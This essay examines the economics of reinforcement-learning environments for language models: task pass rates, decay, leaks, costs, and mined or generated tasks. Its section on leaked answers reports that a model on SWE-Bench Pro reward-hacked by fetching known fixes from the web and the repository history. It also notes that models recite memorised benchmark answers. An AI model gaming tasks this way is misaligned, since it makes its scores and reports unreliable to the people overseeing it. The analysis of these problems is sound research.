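Even a sound task teaches the model only when a group contains both passes and failures. With a group size of G, the chance of such a mixed group is

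1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If a model passes a task 2% of the time, a group of 64 rollouts has a 73% chance of including at least one pass. With a group of 16, the chance is only 28%, and a lab would waste most of its rollouts on that task.

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Some would also take tasks that the current model never solves, since these become useful as it improves. Such a task may be impossible, so one founder wanted another person to have solved it without seeing the answer.

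One success in 64 attempts is weak evidence that a task can be solved if the grader sometimes accepts failed attempts. If a task is impossible and its grader accepts 2% of failures, the chance of at least one apparent success in 64 attempts is 73%, so someone has to read the successful attempt to check it.

At the other end, one interviewee suggested that a lab might drop a task at a pass rate of around 70%. The formula does not explain that threshold, because a group of 64 attempts is almost certain to include both passes and failures at 70%, and has a 96% chance of doing so even at 95%. The more likely reason is that the model has at most 30 percentage points left to gain, and the same chips could run a harder task.

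Models can reach that point quickly. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although leaked answers account for some of the rise. Jerry Wu of Halluminate, which sells financial environments, told Shao that the complexity of its environments has to roughly double every six to eight months to keep challenging the best models. At that rate, complexity would multiply by 8 to 16 in two years.

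Wu sells the replacements. "Complexity" also has no fixed unit here, and can mean longer rollouts, harder reasoning or more files. One task in Halluminate's August benchmark has a data room of 160 files. If complexity grew only through the number of files, a comparable task in 2028 would need 1,280 to 2,560. The cost need not rise as fast, because software can generate much of the extra material, but an expert still has to check the answer, which presumably gets harder with more files.

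### Software decay and leaked answers

Tasks can also break even when the models haven't changed. A coding environment usually comes in a container, a sealed package of software built from a short recipe called a Dockerfile. The recipe downloads other people's software, and that software changes. *Taming the Drift* (2026) classifies 1,040 causes of problems with ageing Dockerfiles and attributes 65.4% of them to an application's dependencies and build process. That figure doesn't measure how often tasks fail. The parts a recipe needs can also disappear. A study quoted in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) notes that Docker Hub, a public library of containers, deletes those that nobody has downloaded for a long time.

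A lab can avoid most of this by storing the finished container instead of the instructions for building it. A copied website is also safe from changes to the original, but after the original is redesigned, a model trained on the copy learns to use pages that no longer exist.

A leaked task still runs and may still be hard to solve honestly, but a model can get the answer without working it out. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-bench Verified, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. The models had evidently seen those tasks in training.

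An environment can also give the model access to the answer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, a researcher at Cursor, used an automated auditor to examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. It usually found the fix on the web, but in 9% of all attempts it searched the repository's history, which still contained later commits (saved changes). After Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

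The score fell by much less than 63% because the model could solve most of these tasks honestly when it had to. For training, though, the 63% matters more, because training reinforces what the model actually did. The fix is inexpensive. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* set-up, for example, the container has no network access and no project history from after the bug report. But programmers use the web and the project history all the time, and a model trained without them gets no practice using them.

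Selling one task to several labs also raises the risk of leaks, because more people and systems handle the solution. There seems to be no public measurement of how often solutions leak this way. Labs pay a premium for exclusive tasks, but at most part of it reflects the risk of leaks, because some makes up for the seller's lost sales and some buys an advantage over competitors.

### The cost per run

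The more training runs a task lasts for, the less it costs per run. A $2,000 task costs $400 per run if it lasts for five runs, as Mechanize assumes, and $1,000 if it lasts for only two. Adding Mechanize's $480 of compute brings the totals to $880 and $1,480.

Faulty tasks raise these figures. In SWE-Bench Pro, 30% of tasks are broken. If a lab had to throw away the same share of the tasks it bought, each sound task would cost about $2,860, or $570 per run over five runs and $1,430 per run over two.

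Using a task in five runs may be realistic even if models improve quickly. Many of a lab's runs are experiments that start from the same earlier version of the model, and the task is just as hard for that version each time. The task stops being useful when the lab moves to a stronger starting model. A lab that runs many experiments on each generation of model can therefore use a task in more runs than a lab that trains each model once.

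Kourabi and Patel report that labs buy copied websites once and reuse them for later models. This fits with the points above, because a website outlasts the tasks set on it. Suppose a lab pays $20,000 for a copied website and $200 each for 200 tasks, or $40,000 for the batch. If it replaces the whole batch twice, it will have spent $120,000 on tasks and $20,000 on the website.

Tasks that the model now solves nearly every time still have some value. Kourabi and Patel report that labs save the records of earlier runs and use them in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL. These tasks can supply worked examples for mid-training at low cost, provided that the grader correctly marked which attempts succeeded.

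## Can environments become as cheap as web text?

Web text cost AI labs very little because people had already written it for their own reasons. Someone answers a question on a forum, and years later a lab copies the page, strips out duplicates and spam, and trains on the rest. Kandpal and Raffel (2025) say in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* that they know of no payment to the people who wrote the text.

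Filtering is cheap too. In 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, released FineWeb, a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Scoring all of it for educational quality took about 6,000 hours of Nvidia H100 time, or roughly $15,000 at $2.50 an hour. Scoring was only one of several steps, but even ten times that amount would be small compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

AI companies now pay to license some text from Reddit, Reuters, Wiley and other owners of large collections. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over about 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 a book. Labs usually pay less than that for an RL task, but the settlement was as much a penalty for piracy as a price for text.

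Kandpal and Raffel also estimated what labs would have spent to hire people to write their training text. They assumed a speed of 30 words a minute and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The text for GPT-4 would then have cost 300 times as much as the model's training run, and the text for DeepSeek-V3 6,000 times as much as that model's run. They chose both assumptions to keep the estimate low. At those rates the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560 to write, whereas its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing.

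Labs have to pay for RL tasks, largely because people rarely write graders for reasons other than RL. Software tests are the main exception, so the cheapest ways to make tasks start from existing code.

### Ten thousand years of tasks

How much this matters depends on how many tasks labs need. In a June 2025 Mechanize essay, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil estimated how much work a model would have to attempt before RL used as much compute as pretraining.

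Barnett and colleagues started with DeepSeek-R1, which trained on about 600,000 maths problems. A person spending five minutes on each would need 50,000 hours, or nearly six years without a break. R1's RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and a run comparable to frontier pretraining would use about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times more. If the group size and the number of passes through the data stay the same, the tasks must contain a thousand times more work, or about 6,000 years of one person's nonstop effort. They round this to 10,000 years and claim only that the order of magnitude is right.

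These years are counted at 24 hours a day, so 10,000 of them make 87.6 million hours. The table shows what that total would cost at the low and high ends of the usual price range for a task, and at $5,800, a low estimate of what Mechanize spends on a week of an engineer's work.

| Length of each task | Tasks needed | At $200 | At $2,000 | At $5,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 11 million | $2.2 billion | $22 billion | $64 billion |
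| 40 hours | 2.2 million | $0.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $13 billion |

The bottom left figure is the least believable because nobody is likely to sell a sound week-long task for $200. Longer tasks reduce the total cost only if their price rises more slowly than their length.

The total also depends on how the lab trains. If it passes through the data twice as often, or doubles the group size, it needs half as many tasks. Using 6,000 years instead of 10,000 cuts every figure by 40%. But pretraining budgets have grown since June 2025, and matching a larger one would take more work. The weakest assumption is probably that compute rises in proportion to human time. A model may use far more compute on an hour of debugging than on twelve five-minute maths problems. The lab would then need fewer hours of tasks.

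Even so, current collections are far smaller than 11 million. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from the code-hosting site GitHub. The largest open collection of RL tasks for the command line, described in *SETA* (2026), has just over 4,500 environments.

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, gives larger numbers in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. He says that some labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor, and that its experts worked 2.5 million hours in a single quarter. At that rate, Mercor's whole network would need 11 years to make the 11 million tasks if each took ten hours of expert work, a figure Foody uses as an example.

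### Reusing what people have already made

A bug fix on GitHub often comes with most of what a task needs, including a test that the developers wrote to confirm it. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) collected about 450,000 such code changes from Python projects and dropped those without tests or a clear link to a reported problem, which left 153,400. A language model then tried to work out how to install each project, and the system ran the tests before and after the fix. After these steps, 21,336 tasks remained, or 4.7% of the original code changes.

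*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 20 programming languages, keeping 32,079 of 29.5 million changes. Model calls to install the projects cost about $1,900, or 6 cents per finished task. Building and testing also took 26,400 hours of computing jobs. At an assumed $1 an hour, the total is under $1 a task, not counting the researchers' time or the model calls used for screening.

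The yield is low partly because the researchers chose to let their agent try each project only once, and about 20% of the installations worked. On a test set of 103 projects, allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the success rate from 27% to 63%. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) has AI agents write tests for code changes that came without any. This greatly enlarges the supply, but the lab then has to check a grader that no developer has relied on.

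Another method is to break working software. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) planted bugs in 128 Python projects and kept those that made an existing test fail. About half of the candidates qualified, giving 50,137 tasks for $1,360 and 20 hours of one researcher's time. That is under 3 cents a task, but it includes written bug reports for only 10,000 of them. Reports for the rest would add about $1,000.

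The cheapest bugs were more useful for training than some that cost more. Simple automatic edits, such as deleting a loop, cost almost nothing, and a small model trained on solutions to the resulting bugs solved 8.6% of SWE-bench Verified. Reversing real code changes cost 5.5 cents per candidate and gave 9.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Asking a language model to insert subtle mistakes gave only 5.7%, even though more of those bugs passed the filter.

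Barnett and colleagues propose a method for longer tasks called replication training. The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and writes its own version. The grader runs both and checks that they behave identically. Early tasks could be small encryption tools, and later ones whole websites or games. The original program supplies the right answer for any input, but someone still has to choose inputs that expose mistakes, and Barnett and colleagues admit that good tests take substantial engineering. If the program is open source, the model may also have seen its code in pretraining and partly recite it.

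Office work produces fewer tests than software work, but its records can also be bought. Constantin (2026) reported in *micro1 commits $1bn to buy company data for training AI agents* that micro1, a San Francisco data company, plans to spend $1 billion in 12 months on companies' internal documents, customer databases and project histories. It pays more than $100,000 for an ordinary partnership and more than $1 million for highly unusual data. It also bid for Spirit Airlines' records in September. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers have acquired defunct startups just for their private code.

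Like web text, these records were produced for other purposes, but their owners can refuse to hand them over. If a $500,000 collection supports 1,000 tasks, it adds $500 to the cost of each task. The buyer may also have to remove personal information, and experts still have to write the prompts and graders.

### Generating whole environments

A lab can also have a model write everything, including the software. In *AutoEnv*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) produced small text-based worlds this way for an average of $4.12 each. Of 100 attempts, 65 passed automatic checks. One check compared two models and rejected any world where the weaker model consistently scored higher, because that world's rewards were probably close to random. When people reviewed the initial ideas, the success rate rose from 60% to 80%. The worlds are closer to puzzles than to workplaces, each with about six possible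 actions and 470 lines of code.

In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built environments closer to business software. Their system made 1,000 applications, such as shops and travel sites, each with a database and ten tasks. They report a cost of $57.09 per 100 samples, or about 6 cents a task if a sample is one application with its tasks.

Two papers report that training on such environments improves agents' performance outside them. Wang and colleagues trained agents only on their generated applications and found that the gains carried over to three outside benchmarks. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), training on just 100 generated command-line environments raised scores on two outside benchmarks from 40.0% to 49.2% and from 23.0% to 29.4%. Generating all 100 took fewer than 3 million tokens, which would cost less than 50 cents per environment even at $15 per million tokens.

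Other gains are much smaller. In *Endless Terminals* (2026), three small models trained on generated command-line tasks improved on a human-made benchmark from 0.0% to 2.2%, 2.2% to 3.4%, and 1.1% to 6.7%. The models started out weak, so these results are little evidence of what a frontier model would learn.

Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, used a coding agent to build copies of the Apple and GitHub websites and two others. A model trained on recorded solutions from these copies succeeded on 83.4% of tasks on the live sites, compared with 73.4% for a model trained on unrelated sites. The training was imitation of a stronger model, not RL, but the result suggests that the copies were realistic enough to be useful. People still had to review each copy, typically three to five times, because early versions had missing features and buttons that didn't work.

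### What the low prices leave out

The generated environments are mostly simpler than the work labs want to automate. In Wang and colleagues' applications, Claude 4.5 Sonnet needed a median of six steps per task. Foody wants tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. Mined code is more realistic, but *SWE-rebench V2* covers only software that fits in one container, which excludes systems with several connected services. Its median task changes 34 lines.

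A cheap task may have a low pass rate because it is faulty, not because it is hard in a useful way. Badertdinov and colleagues had a model flag tasks with likely faults. Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of the clean tasks within three attempts but only 4% of the flagged ones. Their earlier system for labelling tasks judged test quality correctly only 67% of the time, so a lab that filters this way will keep some bad tasks and discard some good ones.

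Adding more environments of the same kind also brings diminishing returns. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Jiaxin Zhang, 2026) describes one project in which the average score roughly doubled as the number of environments grew to a few hundred, then flattened. Awadallah and colleagues likewise conclude that variety matters more than volume. Web text is varied because millions of people wrote about whatever interested them, but a lab has to plan for variety in its environments or buy it.

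Checking may be the largest missing cost. *Endless Terminals* keeps a task only if a strong model solves it at least once in 16 attempts, and about half of the tasks fail. This is affordable because the tasks are short. On a hard software task, where one attempt might cost $4, the same procedure would cost $64 per candidate and $128 per task kept, compared with the 6 cents spent on writing the task.

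Skipping the checks saves money but wastes some of the training. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compares training on raw generated websites with a method that verifies them first. Success on three outside benchmarks was 6.2, 14.2 and 16.5 points higher with the verified sites, and the gains were largest where the benchmark resembled the training tasks. The method with verification also changed the rewards, so verification may not account for the whole improvement.

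### Can AI build environments on its own?

Mechanize, which sells skilled labour of this kind, predicted in August 2025 that labs would move from generated tasks to full-time experts who spend months on the work. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) had argued a month earlier, in *Sweatshop data is over*, that specialists' unwritten knowledge was now the bottleneck. That argument seems to conflict with replication training, which they had just proposed because existing software is so abundant. The two ideas are compatible if the software is free but the tests cost money.

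So far labs seem to want both tasks written by experts and tasks generated automatically from code. The number of hours experts work through Mercor is growing fast, as Mechanize would expect. But Kourabi and Patel think leading labs also mine and modify code automatically, and there is no public sign that the labs have stopped.

Foody argues that "only humans can measure the frontier in most domains". He says a lab trying to improve its best model cannot rely on that model to write the criteria for spotting its own mistakes, because it may get half the criteria wrong. He makes exceptions for mathematics, some coding, and cybersecurity, where one agent can attack while another defends. A weaker model can also learn from tasks that a stronger one writes.

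The builder of a task can have information that the solver lacks. If a model creates a bug by deleting a line from a large program, the bug's location is known, even if the model could not have found it otherwise. Foody, whose company Mercor earns its money from human experts, therefore overstates the case when he calls the need for them almost a matter of definition. His argument is much stronger for a legal memo or a slide deck, where there is no hidden answer to check against and the grader has to recognise good work.

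In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Greenblatt guessed that engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environments. He therefore thought a model would have to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time before it could do this mostly alone, and he expected that in about three years, in 2028. He expected the change to be gradual, with AI giving people substantial help until then.

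Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Such help speeds up writing an environment's software more than any other part of the job. Models have improved less at judging the result. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found that recent models preferred their own output to better human work and tended to rely on their first attempts. A model with those habits would probably approve a weak grader it had written.

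This is also a problem for Greenblatt's threshold. Forecasts of how long a task AI can complete usually rely on tasks that are easy to check, but it isn't easy to check whether an environment is good. A model could pass the 24-hour mark and still build environments that train models to do the wrong thing. A lab can test for this without an expert by training a model on the environments and measuring it on outside tasks, but each test requires a training run.

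If labs can generate most tasks but not all, experts will still account for much of the cost. Suppose labs generate nine in ten of the 11 million tasks at $128 each, including checks, and experts make the rest at $2,000 each. The total is about $3.5 billion, of which $2.2 billion pays for the experts' tasks.
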